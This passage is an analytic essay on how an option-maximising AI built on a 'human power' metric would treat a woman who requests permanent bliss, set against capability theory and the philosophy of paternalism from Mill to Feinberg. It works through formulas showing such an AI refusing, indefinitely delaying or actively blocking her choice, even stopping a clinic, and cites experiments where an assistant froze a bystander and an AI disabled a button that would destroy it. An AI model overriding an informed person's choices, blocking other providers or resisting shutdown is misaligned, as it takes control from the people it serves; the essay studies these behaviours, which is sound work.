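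Their analysis of commands comes closer to the standard case. A person wants the AI to do either A or B, and at each step she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. In the standard case, A could be "put me into permanent bliss" and B "leave me as I am". Before she speaks, the AI commits itself to a number *k*. It will act once she has given an order and confirmed it *k* − 1 times. If any confirmation fails, the procedure starts again. Every answer takes one period, and the factor γ_h discounts her goal for the delay. Her capability to attain whichever goal she has is then

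C = γ_h^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k [1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k])

The numerator is the discounted chance that she answers correctly *k* times running. The square brackets contain the chance that her answers conflict and she has to begin again. With γ_h = 0.99 and a 10% error rate, the formula gives:

| Number of answers, k | Confirmations | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.958 |
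| 4 | 3 | 0.941 |

The best value is *k* = 2, so the AI asks her to confirm once and then obeys. One confirmation cuts the chance that it does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%, and a second would prevent too few mistakes to justify the extra wait. (For the same numbers, Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper describes the AI as asking back twice, while the 2026 paper describes it as asking once.) If she errs only one time in a hundred, the formula gives obeying at once as the best choice. For a much more patient person, with γ_h = 0.9999 and a 10% error rate, it gives three confirmations. The number stays finite as long as delay makes her worse off, so asking for confirmation never amounts to refusing. An AI that maximised channel capacity would not ask at all, because that measure does not account for human mistakes.

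This result is less reassuring for the woman in the standard case than it looks, because the model leaves out what makes her case hard. Heitzig and Potham assume here that γ_r, the weight the AI gives to later power, is zero, so it makes no difference to the AI that A leaves her with no options and B leaves her with eight. The AI can choose only how many confirmations to require, so it cannot refuse, and the game ends once it has acted. They argue informally that the AI would eventually obey because she could not otherwise attain her goal. This argument has some force, but the goal is one of nine, and an AI that cares about the other eight might give it up.

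### When later power counts

Heitzig and Potham's informal prediction about self-harm applies to an AI that does weigh later power. They predict that it would supply the means only to a person who would most probably not use them. The AI would balance the extra power she has while she holds the means against the power she would lose by using them. Heitzig and Potham do not say how unlikely she must be to use them, but their formula allows a calculation for the standard case.

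With the same simplifications as in the earlier table of long-term power, a period in which she can attain *n* goals costs 1/*n*. Ordinary life therefore costs 1/8 per period, and life with a standing offer of bliss costs 1/9 until she accepts and 1 in every period after that. Let *p* be the chance that she accepts in any given period, and γ the weight of each period relative to the one before. Making the offer pays only if

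p < (1 − γ)(1/n − 1/(n + 1)) / (γ(1 − 1/n))

In the numerator, 1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1) is the saving from one more option during a single period. In the denominator, 1 − 1/*n* is the extra cost of a period in bliss compared with a period of ordinary life. The factor (1 − γ)/γ is there because the saving is set against a loss that begins in the next period and never ends. The whole expression simplifies to (1 − γ)/(γ(*n*² − 1)), which gives these limits:

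| Goals she can be sure of without bliss | Highest acceptable p, γ = 0.9 | Highest acceptable p, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7% | 0.34% |
| 4 | 0.74% | 0.067% |
| 8 | 0.18% | 0.016% |
| 32 | 0.011% | 0.001% |

For the woman with eight goals and γ at 0.99, the AI would have to be more than 99.98% sure, in every period, that she would turn the offer down. This limit, about a one in 6,200 chance that she accepts, is the same as for an offer made only once, because a standing offer repeats the same gamble. The AI therefore makes the option available only to people who are almost certain to decline it, which is a far stricter test than the words "most probably" suggest.

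The limit also falls steeply as her other prospects improve. It is about sixteen times lower for someone with 32 goals than for someone with eight. If the designers raise η from 1 to 2, making the AI more averse to periods of low power, the limit for eight goals falls to about 0.003%.

A woman who sincerely asks for bliss will accept it with a probability close to 1. The formula favours offering it only if γ is below 1/64, meaning the AI gives the next period less than 1/64 of the weight it gives the present one. An AI with γ_r at zero meets that condition, but one with any ordinary concern for the future does not.

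Her sincerity therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In the confirmation model, the AI moves closer to obeying each time she repeats the request, because a mistake becomes less likely. In the model that counts later power, repetition strengthens the case for withholding bliss, because it is evidence that she will go through with it. An AI that formed no beliefs about her goals would ignore this evidence, but its default estimate of one in nine is still hundreds of times too high at γ = 0.99.

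In their 2025 version of the self-harm prediction, Heitzig and Potham add that the AI must believe the person to be "sufficiently rational". A rational person is usually safe with a kitchen knife or a car. In the standard case, the woman is rational but not safe, because she will do what she says she will do.

A formal result from Heitzig and Potham's example of the button that destroys the AI supports this picture. The example also includes a button that only pauses the AI, which the person can undo. For most settings, the AI disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button working. In one simulation, γ_r is 0.99 and the AI's help raises her baseline power from 90 to 100. The AI leaves the pause button working if the chance that she presses it is below about one in eleven, but disables the destroy button unless the chance that she presses it is negligible. The example is only an analogy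 for the woman's request, since the AI values its survival solely for what that adds to her power. But the same reasoning leads it to tolerate a reversible loss of options much more readily than an irreversible one.

The AI's maximisation is also "soft": it sometimes takes a lower-scoring action, which gives the woman a small chance of success. In their 2025 grid experiment, Heitzig and Potham set the parameter that governs softness to 5. If an AI with that setting and γ at 0.99 had to choose between never offering bliss and offering it to somebody certain to accept at once, it would make the offer about once in 31,000 decisions. A lower setting would make the offer more common, but it would also make the AI's other low-scoring actions more common, including those nobody had asked for.

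### From assumptions to responses

Delay is the least stable of the five responses. Suppose the AI weighs later power and decides afresh in each period whether to grant the request. Waiting one more period lets her keep her eight goals a little longer, so the AI prefers waiting to acting. The same is true in every later period, so the delay becomes a refusal.

An AI that can bind itself might avoid this problem. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI has a reason to make binding commitments, because a person can plan better when she knows how it will act. It could promise her bliss on a fixed date, and the promise would count as a ninth option throughout the wait. If she is certain to accept, and the AI does not discount the promise for being far off, making the promise serves the AI's objective better than not making it once the wait is long enough. The wait must be at least 40 periods with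 γ at 0.9 and 414 with γ at 0.99, which is more than 34 years if a period is a month. If the AI discounts her distant goals at the same rate as her later power, no wait is long enough, because a remote promise adds too little to her present power.

If a clinic across town performs the procedure, the AI has a reason to stop the clinic as well as to decline to offer the procedure itself. The metric scores what the woman can attain, whoever provides it, so the same calculation applies in both cases. Stopping the clinic would also take an option away from its doctor. If the doctor has eight goals and loses one, that adds 1/7 − 1/8, or about 0.018 per period, to the total. The woman's entry into bliss would add 0.875 per period, 49 times as much. So the AI would stop at declining only if it could not block the clinic, or if blocking it would greatly harm other people.

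An AI that counted only its user's options would give no weight to the doctor's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes grid tests in which an assistant serves a user while a bystander is present. Whether the assistant maximised the user's empowerment or tried to infer her goal, the bystander ended up with less control over its surroundings than when the assistant acted at random. In one version, the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do this, since it planned around the bystander's movements. A doctor who offered to end the user's options would threaten what the AI maximises more directly than the bystander did, who was only in the way.

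The five responses in the standard case therefore rest on different assumptions:

| Response | Assumptions that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Assist | The AI ignores her later power, and she almost never gives a command by mistake |
| Ask for confirmation, then assist | The AI ignores her later power, and perhaps one command in ten is a mistake |
| Delay, then assist | The AI weighs her later power, has bound itself to a date, and does not discount the promise for the long wait |
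| Decline to supply | The AI weighs her later power but cannot stop other suppliers, or could do so only at great cost to other people |
| Actively block | The AI weighs her later power and can stop other suppliers cheaply |

The last three rows also assume that designers have modelled bliss as a state that continues.

The mathematics does not fix the value of γ_r, but designers have strong reasons to make it high. With γ_r at zero, an AI would grant the woman's request, but it would also accept a plan that gave her one more option today and crippled her tomorrow. Heitzig and Potham set γ_r to 0.99 in their grid experiment to make the robot farsighted. At that value, an AI able to stop every supplier would block her.

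## What the capability approach says about giving up a capability for good

Heitzig and Potham's metric borrows from Amartya Sen, but Sen and later capability theorists might object to how an AI built on it would treat the woman in the standard case. They developed the capability approach to judge how well economies and governments serve people, and they seldom discuss anyone who wants to lose nearly all her capabilities at once. But they do discuss people who fast, take vows of celibacy or ruin their health with drugs, and their disagreements about those people are relevant to her request.

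### Fasting and starving

Sen compares a rich person who is fasting with a poor person who is starving. Suppose neither has eaten for three days and both are in the same physical condition. Being well nourished is a functioning, and both of them lack it. But the rich person could eat if she chose to, so she has the capability to be well nourished, and the poor person does not. A government that recorded only functionings would record the two cases as identical.

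Begon (2015) notes in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* that Sen used this contrast against the philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose rival measure includes benefits that people receive without doing anything to get them. Sen complained that the measure did not distinguish between the two people. Begon thinks this complaint is uncharitable because Cohen's measure also includes freedom.

The contrast also suggests that having alternatives can be part of what a person is doing. If thieves emptied the rich person's kitchen on the second day, she would eat no less than she had planned, but she would no longer be fasting in the full sense, because she would have no food to decline. Similarly, the woman can prefer permanent bliss to her eight other goals only until the procedure is over.

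Economists often value a set of options only for the best thing in it. On this view, a customer who wants one of a baker's eight kinds of bread is no worse off if the other seven sell out. Likewise, if bliss is what the woman wants most, she is no worse off for losing her other goals. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, asks whether this view is as reasonable as economists assume, since freedom may be valuable in itself as well as a means to getting what one wants.

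Sen then separates three questions that people tend to confuse: how much freedom someone has, how much that freedom matters to her well-being, and how it bears on which actions are right. The human power metric measures only the amount of freedom, but an AI that maximises the metric acts as though it also determined which actions are right. On Sen's view, a person could accept the metric's figure for the woman's loss and still deny that anybody may stop her.

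Sen also thinks it may be especially bad for one person to deliberately violate another's freedom, even if what people can do ends up much the same. This lets him distinguish forced bliss from chosen bliss, which the metric scores almost the same. It also counts against an AI that restrains the woman, since the AI would be interfering with her freedom.

### Why Nussbaum's rule gives no verdict

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned the capability approach into a theory of what governments owe their citizens. She lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason (the ability to form and examine a plan for one's life); affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that justice requires governments to bring everyone up to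 a minimum level, or threshold, of each.

Nussbaum's general rule is that policy should aim at capability and leave functioning to the person. Foltin (2025), in *Problém autonómie subjektu v Nussbaumovej teórii spôsobilostí*, a Slovak study of autonomy in her theory, illustrates the rule with food. The state must ensure that every citizen can be well nourished, but it may not force someone to break a religious fast. Nussbaum does not object to lifelong celibacy either. A monk may give up sexual satisfaction for a spiritual life that he values more.

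Someone who fasts can eat tomorrow, though, and a monk can leave his monastery. The woman in the standard case would give up the capability itself, so the two halves of the rule conflict. Being in bliss is a functioning, so the choice of it should be hers. But being able to think, plan and make friends are capabilities, so policy should protect them. Blocking her choice would force her to keep these capabilities, but not to use them.

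Changing her circumstances also could not undo her loss. Foltin explains that Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are developed abilities such as literacy, from combined ones, which also require favourable circumstances. A literate woman whose government forbids her to work has the ability but not the real freedom, and a change in the law would restore that freedom. Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, likewise argues that a capability combines an internal ability with an external opportunity. Permanent bliss takes away the ability itself, whereas locking the kitchen takes away only the opportunity.

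The rule also leaves unclear when people must have their capabilities. According to Brune, Sen uses "capability" for what a person could do or be at a particular moment, and the woman could do a great deal when she asks for bliss. If justice requires only that people reach adulthood with their central capabilities in place, her government has done its duty. If it requires them to have those capabilities at every later moment, permanent bliss is a failure of justice whoever brings it about. Brune leans towards the second reading because he thinks the approach must aim to bring people up to the threshold permanently. Designers of an option-preserving AI face a similar question when they decide how much weight to give a person's later power.

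### Nussbaum's exceptions

Nussbaum allows exceptions to her rule. *Capabilities for All?* (Begon 2017) collects passages in which Nussbaum allows the state to require a functioning, or to stop people from giving up a capability. Together with Foltin's remarks on children, these passages suggest three grounds for an exception.

| Ground for the exception | Nussbaum's examples | Does it reach the standard case? |
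|---|---|---|
| A child needs certain functionings now in order to have capabilities later | Compulsory schooling | No, because the woman is an adult |
| Some functionings are too important to leave wholly to choice | Health and safety rules, bans on risky activities such as drug use | Probably, because bliss ends practical reason and affiliation even if the body stays healthy |
| An adult wants to sign away a major capability permanently | Voluntary slavery, suicide, drug use, female genital cutting | Yes, directly |

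A functioning can be necessary for keeping or gaining capabilities, and schooling is the clearest example. A seven-year-old who never goes to lessons will not be able to read at twenty, so leaving the choice to her would defeat the purpose of giving people choices. Health is similar for adults, because a person who ruins her health will be unable to do many other things. But she usually keeps some capabilities, and she may have good reasons for taking the risk.

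The last ground fits the woman almost exactly. Nussbaum has in mind adults who, apparently without coercion, want to give up a major capability for good, and she thinks we will frequently consider interference justified. Her example, voluntary slavery, is part of an old argument about whether a free person may sign away her freedom. "Frequently" leaves room for cases where interference isn't justified, but permanent bliss is unlikely to be one of them, since it removes nearly every capability on her list at once.

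Two of Nussbaum's supporting ideas work less well here. She supposes that people who do not yet value literacy or free speech will come to value them through experience. This may be true of someone who has never had the chance to read, but the woman has had her capabilities all her life and wants to give them up anyway. Nussbaum also takes it as a good sign that people who have learned to read, for instance, do not wish to unlearn it. People who chose bliss might not wish to go back either, but that would be poor evidence for its value, because a person who has lost the power to want anything else cannot report that she made a mistake.

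Nussbaum also says that a life with no functioning of any kind would be hard to applaud, however many opportunities it contained. The human power metric would not score such a life any lower for its lack of functioning. Nussbaum and the AI would probably both stop the woman from entering bliss, but Nussbaum would also regret it if the woman then made no use of the life she had been made to keep.

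### Where bliss fits among Claassen's categories

Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, examines Nussbaum's statements about these exceptions and derives five categories of functionings that a capability theory will more or less unavoidably promote. Capability theorists have usually described such cases as rare, but Claassen argues that some of the categories tend to expand and might eventually lead a government to promote functionings widely. This might happen with health, for example. If the state may ban a drug because it ruins people's bodies, it has some reason to ban tobacco, and perhaps to restrict sugar.

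Claassen's test links paternalism to promoting functionings instead of capabilities, and keeping the woman out of bliss does not obviously promote a functioning. It would if the state stopped her because she ought to go on reasoning and having relationships. If the state stopped her only so that she would remain *able* to do these things, it would be protecting capabilities, as the general rule requires. Claassen's test would then not count this as paternalism, though the ordinary test plainly would, because the state would be overriding an informed adult for her own good. This suggests that Claassen's test works well for fasting and seat belts but misses the kind of interference at issue here.

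Claassen also says that how paternalist a capability theory becomes depends on how high it sets the thresholds, how long its list of basic capabilities is, and how it treats people's responsibility for losing capabilities through their own choices. The first two make little difference to the woman. Lower thresholds would leave people freer to take risks with their health, but someone in permanent bliss has no practical reason left and falls below any threshold for it. Claassen and Marcus Düwell have proposed a shorter list that protects only the capabilities a person needs to act as an agent, and she would lose those.

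The remaining issue is responsibility, which can usually be settled after the choice. If a man gambles away his food money, a government can let him gamble, then feed him while it decides how much of the loss he should bear. The decision can't wait in the case of permanent bliss, because nobody can give the woman her capabilities back. A capability theorist must decide beforehand whether her choice ends society's duty to her or whether the duty includes preventing the choice. Foltin comes close to this difficulty when he asks what Nussbaum would have governments do about adults who steadily undermine their own capabilities, for example by living unhealthily or refusing education. He concludes that she resolves this for children and leaves it open for adults. She does take a side on permanent surrender, but her list of prohibited practices does not provide the missing account of responsibility.

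### Carter on valuing freedom without a list

In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014), Ian Carter traces these difficulties to two conflicting aims. Capability theorists emphasise capabilities to avoid paternalism, but they also emphasise functionings to avoid fetishism, which means valuing opportunities for their own sake and forgetting what people get out of them. Carter sets out three accounts of how functionings and capabilities are related, some more paternalist than others, and finds that theorists move back and forth between them. As Begon reports it, even the least paternalist account needs a list of valuable functionings to determine which capabilities people should have.

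Carter therefore proposes a fourth account, on which freedom also has "non-specific" value, meaning that it matters whatever a person might do with it, including things most people would call bad for her. Where possible, a government with this view would give a disabled person money to spend as she liked instead of paying for an operation that gave her basic mobility. Carter argues that only this account would remove all traces of paternalism from the capability approach.

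Neutrality about how people use their freedom isn't enough to let the woman choose permanent bliss. It means nobody could tell her that bliss is a worse use of her freedom than friendship or work, but it only settles which options count, not whether she may reduce their number. The human power metric is already neutral in this way, and an AI that maximises it would still block her. If a government or an AI must keep non-specific freedom high, permanent bliss is about the worst thing she could choose.

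The conclusion changes if people have a *claim* to non-specific freedom, as they might have a claim to money that somebody owes them. Someone with a claim can usually waive it. Carter values freedom in this way because doing so treats a person as an end in herself, which seems to fit better with a claim than with a quantity to maximise. But there may be some claims that nobody can waive. Carter's account removes paternalism about what a person chooses, but a further argument would be needed to show that she may make a choice that leaves her with no further choices.

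### Begon on control over domains of life

Begon's *Capabilities for All?* goes further in the woman's favour. It begins with people who cannot use, or do not value, a capability on Nussbaum's list. Nussbaum includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction, for example, but many asexual people don't feel they lack anything and resent the suggestion that they need a cure. Begon proposes defining capabilities as control over important domains of life instead of opportunities for particular valued activities. An asexual person, a monk and an advocate of free love can all want control over their own sexual lives, even though they disagree about how to live.

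The change alters what the state owes people. Nussbaum defines the capability for bodily health as the opportunity to be healthy, which one may decline. Begon defines it as the power to decide what condition one's body is in, even if most people would call the result unhealthy. She accepts that, under her view, consenting adults could choose genital cutting or the removal of a healthy limb, and she counts this as an advantage. She would support the government helping with some of these choices as well as tolerating them.

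In a footnote she comes close to the standard case. She writes that people need not choose a life that involves autonomy, or maintain their autonomy over time. Autonomy matters to her as a means by which people pursue their own idea of a good life, so she seems to have no ground for stopping the woman if that idea is permanent bliss. She might even have a ground for helping the woman, since emotion and sensory experience are plausible candidates for central domains and the woman wants to change one or both. Her view doesn't settle what an AI designed around control would do, which depends on its design.

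However, someone who chooses permanent bliss gives up more control than anyone Begon describes. A man who has a leg removed gives up some control over how he moves, but he still decides where to live, whom to marry and what to think. The woman would use her control over one or two domains to end her control over all of them. Begon's footnote, taken literally, covers this, but Begon may have been thinking of someone who enters a strict religious order, who can usually still leave.

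Begon's 2015 paper gives reasons both for and against letting people give up a capability for good. She argues that people need control over whether to use the options they have, and also over which options they have. Closing off eight goals would be a striking exercise of the second kind of control. But she insists that freedom should be secure. She compares a disabled woman who can go out because volunteers are kind enough to help with one whose helpers have to obey her. Sen treats the two cases alike, but Begon thinks that only the second woman has the freedom that policy should promote, since the volunteers' goodwill may run out. A woman in permanent bliss would depend on other people to feed her and maintain the equipment, and she could not complain if they stopped.

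However, Begon allows that someone can have control without being able to choose at the time. If doctors give an unconscious patient a treatment *because* she would have wanted it, her preference has determined the result. If carers kept the woman in bliss because she had told them to, her preference could determine what happened to her for years. Her control would be limited, because she could never revise the instruction. Still, it distinguishes her from someone an AI had forced into bliss, although both would have 0 bits of power.

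The same paper helps with an objection from the opposite side. Cohen holds that people can benefit without exercising any freedom, as a baby does when someone feeds it, and he criticises Sen for an "athletic" picture in which people benefit only from what they achieve. Permanent bliss seems to be an extreme case of such passive benefit, and a theory that counted only capabilities would leave it out. Begon replies that capabilities are a goal for public policy, not a complete account of what makes a life go well. She can therefore grant that the woman might be very well off in bliss, but she would still object to a government that imposed bliss on people without regard to their wishes, even if they liked it.

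Begon addresses her argument only to people who accept liberal principles. A perfectionist, who thinks that some ways of living are better and that the state may promote them, will reject her conclusion about limbs and presumably a similar conclusion about bliss.

### When a person's wishes have adapted to her circumstances

According to Foltin, Nussbaum insists on a list, despite the trouble it creates, mainly because people adapt their wishes to what they think they can get. A woman who has known only subordination may say that she is content, perhaps because she fears reprisals or has never seen an alternative. If governments took such statements at face value, they would have no reason to change an unjust arrangement. A list of capabilities gives them a standard that does not depend on how much people have learned to put up with.

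The worry does not apply to the woman in the standard case, who has eight attainable goals and knows it. It would apply to someone who asked for bliss because she was poor, isolated and without prospects. Foltin mentions that choosing assisted dying can look autonomous even when a lack of social support has influenced the choice, and a request for bliss could arise in the same way. A capability theorist would want to supply the missing opportunities before treating the request as settled.

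An option-maximising AI would also try to supply them if it could. If it could not, it would treat this second woman's bliss as a small loss. Capability theory would be most suspicious of her request, even though granting it lowers the AI's metric the least.

Foltin, however, doubts that Nussbaum's solution is stable. To protect people from adapted wishes, she relies on a list that looks to him like a specific, Aristotelian picture of the good life, which she risks imposing on people who reject it. It is unclear who has the authority to decide whether a wish is autonomous or adapted. An official who applied the idea of adapted wishes too freely could dismiss any request for bliss as the product of hidden deprivation. Foltin also argues that Nussbaum concentrates on external conditions such as food, schooling and legal rights, and says less about obstacles inside the mind. He draws on a distinction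 between political autonomy, which is having the resources to act, and moral autonomy, which is being able to choose for considered reasons. The woman's eight goals show that she has political autonomy, but they don't prove that she has moral autonomy.

### How the theory differs from an option-maximising AI

Nussbaum would probably agree with the AI about the standard case, but for different reasons, and those reasons lead to different conclusions in many other cases.

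Nussbaum's theory sets thresholds, although Brune points out that capability theorists disagree about these and that some prefer a principle of equality. Suppose that two of the woman's eight goals are to pilot aircraft and to dive in deep water, and that she wants an ear operation that would rule out both for good. Her power would fall from 3 bits to about 2.6, and an AI that maximises power over the long term would count this as a loss in every later period. Nussbaum's list doesn't include flying or diving, so if the woman would still be well above the threshold for health and everything else on the list, a government would have no reason under the theory to interfere. The AI's metric penalises low power more heavily than it rewards high power, but it sets no level above which a person has enough and can decide for herself whether to give some up.

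The theory also requires public justification. Nussbaum presents her list as something that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept for political purposes, an idea she takes from John Rawls, who called it an overlapping consensus. She lets each nation set the exact thresholds, which Foltin criticises because a majority could set them too low for a minority. Begon adds that a government's reasons can themselves be insulting. For example, an atheist could be insulted to hear that religious expression is essential to any dignified life. A government could instead tell her that it is part of some people's idea of a good life, so everybody should have the opportunity. A government that blocked the woman would owe her reasons of this second sort. An AI's designers could also defend their metric in public, but its calculations would be the same whether or not anyone accepted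 the defence.

Finally, an option-maximising AI and Nussbaum's state both leave a person alone when she declines to use an option, but for different reasons. The AI does so because using an option doesn't change its score, and the state does so because the decision is hers. If a long religious fast threatened her life, the AI would have the same kind of reason to force-feed her as it has to keep someone out of bliss. A government that followed Nussbaum's general rule would presume that it may not force-feed her, and would need a strong reason to override that presumption.

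Begon extends this respect to the refusal of a capability itself, and so would probably let the woman go ahead. Nussbaum would not, but she would have to explain why she would override the woman's refusal and not the monk's, and the woman could dispute the explanation. An AI that maximised the woman's options would treat anything she said in reply only as evidence of how likely she was to go through with it.

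## Arguments over whether people may give up their freedom for good

Nussbaum's example of voluntary slavery has a long history. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) argued that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him to do anything. Yet he approved of courts treating contracts to sell oneself into slavery as void. Philosophers still disagree about whether he contradicted himself. The woman in the standard case also wants to make one choice that rules out all her later ones, though she is not selling herself to anyone.

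### Mill's argument about slavery

Mill's argument takes up only part of a paragraph, and it helps to separate the steps:

1. Society should leave a person's voluntary acts alone, unless they affect others, out of consideration for his liberty.
2. His choice is evidence that he finds the thing desirable, or at least endurable, and he generally does best by pursuing his good in his own way.
3. Someone who sells himself as a slave gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act.
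4. He therefore defeats the purpose for which society lets him dispose of himself.
5. Once he is a slave, the fact that he stays one is no evidence that slavery suits him, because he is not free to leave.
6. So the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free".

The points about liberty (steps 3 and 4) and evidence (step 5) both seem to apply to permanent bliss. The woman will never use her liberty again, and her remaining in bliss will not show that she was right to choose it. The evidence is even weaker than in the slave's case, since a slave can at least complain.

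But Mill is discussing a contract, and he concludes that nobody should enforce it. He does not say that the police should stop a man who wants to obey someone else all his life. Pérez Salazar (2021), in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, points out that the slave can leave if the contract is void, whereas if it were valid, the master could ask the authorities to catch him and bring him back by force, as Roman law allowed until the time of the emperor Diocletian.

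This remedy would not help the woman. No contract keeps her in bliss, so a court could not release her by declaring one void. Protecting her future liberty would mean stopping her beforehand or stopping whoever supplies the procedure. Mill was unsure about punishing suppliers. He thought people should be free to gamble, but he would not decide whether the state may punish the keeper of a gambling house when it must let the gambler go free.

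### Whether Mill contradicts himself

In his influential essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. One is that interfering with people usually has bad consequences. The other is that a person's ability to choose is valuable in itself. Dworkin observes that this second argument can justify more paternalism than one might expect, because it gives a reason to stop people from destroying that ability.

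The philosopher C. L. Ten finds the slavery argument unclear. In *Weak Paternalism*, on the Victorian Web, he notes that people give up some freedom whenever they sign a contract, and that they may reasonably accept a net loss of freedom for income or comfort. Mill even opposed intervention against Mormon polygamy because the women had married voluntarily, though he described the practice as riveting the chains of half the community. If people may trade much of their freedom for other goods, it is not obvious why they may not trade all of it.

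Ten suggests a way to make Mill consistent. Suppose a man sells himself into slavery, comes to hate his condition after a few years and refuses to work, and his master goes to court. If the court enforces the contract, it helps the master harm someone who no longer consents. Refusing to enforce it therefore prevents harm to others, which Mill always allowed as a reason for the law to act, and is not paternalism. On this reading, a man may still serve a master for life if he stays willing. The courts could even enforce a limited "slavery" contract that came up for renewal often.

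Mill himself seems to have been stricter. Pérez Salazar cites an 1871 letter in which Mill called for stringent laws against contracts that bound Chinese labourers to particular employers in the United States. Although these contracts ran for a fixed term, he called them a form of slavery and thought it might help to make entering into them a crime. In his *Principles of Political Economy*, he also said that courts refuse to enforce some promises because of "the general policy of the state", as well as in the interest of the person who made them. Some of his reasons may therefore have concerned society as a whole.

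The two readings of Mill lead to opposite conclusions about permanent bliss. Taken literally, his argument counts more strongly against bliss than against slavery, since a slave can still form opinions, make friends and plan an escape. On Ten's reading, it gives no reason to stop the woman from choosing bliss. She has no master, nobody will ask a court to force her to do anything, and she will never become unwilling. Ten's argument would apply only if she had signed an agreement telling her carers to ignore any sign that she wanted to come out, and in the standard case she will give no such sign.

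In *Mill versus paternalism*, Arneson (1980) defends Mill's ban on paternalism by distinguishing freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for the results. Blocking a person's choice may give her more freedom later, but it reduces her autonomy. The human power metric measures something close to freedom in this sense but has no term for autonomy, so an AI that maximises it can treat blocking the woman as a gain to her.

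Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, agrees that freedom matters mainly as a means to autonomy, but he thinks "autonomy" can mean two things. Shallow autonomy concerns a single choice, while deep autonomy is being a person who rules her own life. Somebody who wants a coffee, and is content to want it, exercises shallow autonomy by drinking one. When the two conflict, Sneddon thinks it can be right to limit the choice for the sake of deep autonomy.

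The woman's request is an autonomous choice that would end her self-rule, so Sneddon's ranking gives a reason to restrain her. This reason covers fewer cases than the AI's. If she wanted the ear operation that would rule out flying and diving, it would count as a loss under the metric, but Sneddon would have no cause to object because she would still govern her own life afterwards. Sneddon disagrees with Arneson's 1980 position on what respect for autonomy requires. Blocking her violates autonomy if autonomy is a right to decide, but may preserve it if autonomy is a condition that a person can be in or lose.

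### Maximising a person's freedom over time

Dworkin draws a principle from the slavery case. As Sneddon quotes it, the principle allows interference "only to preserve a wider range of freedom" for the person whose choice is restricted. Dworkin thinks it fits the ban on selling oneself, and also laws requiring motorcycle helmets and seat belts, and adding fluoride to public water. A helmet law restricts a rider slightly now but protects the choices he could make after an accident.

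Dworkin calls the principle very narrow, and the word "only" makes it a limit on when one may interfere. The legal scholar Donald Regan defended a more ambitious idea, that one may restrict a person's freedom now to maximise it over her whole life. This is the closest human precedent for an option-maximising AI, which makes the same trade-off but measures freedom in bits. Regan held the idea much more tentatively than a machine would. In *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment* (Regan, 1983), a revised version of an earlier essay, he says that he reaches no general conclusions in which he has much confidence.

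One of Regan's examples is a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet. Another, which Dworkin also uses, contrasts seat belts with mountain climbing. Wearing a seat belt is a trivial burden compared with the risk it removes, whereas the benefits of climbing may be worth the danger. But Ten argues that this comparison depends on whose values one uses. Some drivers detest seat belts, and climbing looks worthwhile partly because other people admire it.

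A rule based only on freedom over time would avoid this charge of favouritism, but it would interfere far more often. Suppose a climber with forty years ahead of her plans a three-week expedition that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing her. On average, the trip would take away nearly five months of life in which she could have made choices, while a ban would remove one option for three weeks. The rule would therefore count against the trip, and similar calculations would count against smoking, motorcycling, rich food and many dangerous jobs. To let her climb, a defender of the rule would have to say that climbing matters to her in a way that the amount of freedom does not capture.

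A defender could also reply that constant supervision is a loss of freedom, so a sensible maximiser would seldom interfere. This reply has some force when the maximiser is a state that relies on inspectors and fines. It has less when the maximiser is an AI that can remove an option quietly, and hardly any in the standard case, where a single intervention would keep eight goals open for decades. Even a much weaker rule, which allowed interference only to prevent a total and irreversible loss of freedom, would apply to the woman. The threat of constant interference is a good reason to reject the general rule, but it doesn't show that she should be allowed to choose permanent bliss.

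Regan also argues that a person's later self can count as somebody else. If the motorcyclist has a bad accident and comes to regret his attitude to risk, he is in the relevant respect a different person from the man who set out without a helmet. Riding without one then harms another person, and even Mill would let the state prevent that. Ten replies that the argument fails for the worst injuries, because a rider who dies at once, or whose brain damage leaves him unable to form new values, never becomes a later self who could regret anything. Regan's argument would therefore allow the state to prevent a broken back but not a death. It also fails for permanent bliss, because the woman will never again be able to reject the values she had when she chose it.

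*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* gives a version of the argument that does not depend on regret. It draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that a person may have only a weak psychological connection to who she will be many years from now. If so, it can be wrong to let her do to her future self what it would be wrong to let her do to others. The paper's example is a young adult whose drinking leads to liver failure and depression fifty years later.

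A woman in permanent bliss would have so little in common with the woman who asked for it that the choice can look like putting a stranger into bliss without her consent. But calling her a victim assumes that a life without freedom is bad for someone however good it feels. Unlike the old alcoholic, who is plainly badly off, she feels wonderful. And if she really is a new person, the procedure that supposedly harmed her also created her, so she never had eight goals to lose.

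### Feinberg on a life that belongs to the person living it

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) gives the woman her best defence. Arneson quotes the book's central claim, that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Feinberg calls this personal sovereignty, and it includes the right to waive or give away future freedom, and even sovereignty itself, so the woman may give up her freedom.

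Arneson illustrates the position with young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, though they know that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, the regret they expect is no reason for the law to stop them, because the present self has authority over the future one. This is also a reply to Regan, since it implies that the woman's future freedom is hers to give up and nobody else may preserve it for her.

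Feinberg compares a person's sovereignty with a nation's. As Arneson notes, a country may base its policies on dreams and delusions without giving its neighbours the right to invade. One can extend the comparison to Texas, which exercised its sovereignty to give it up when it joined the United States in 1845. This supports the woman's choice only partly, because Texans went on voting and making plans under their new government, and she would no longer do anything similar.

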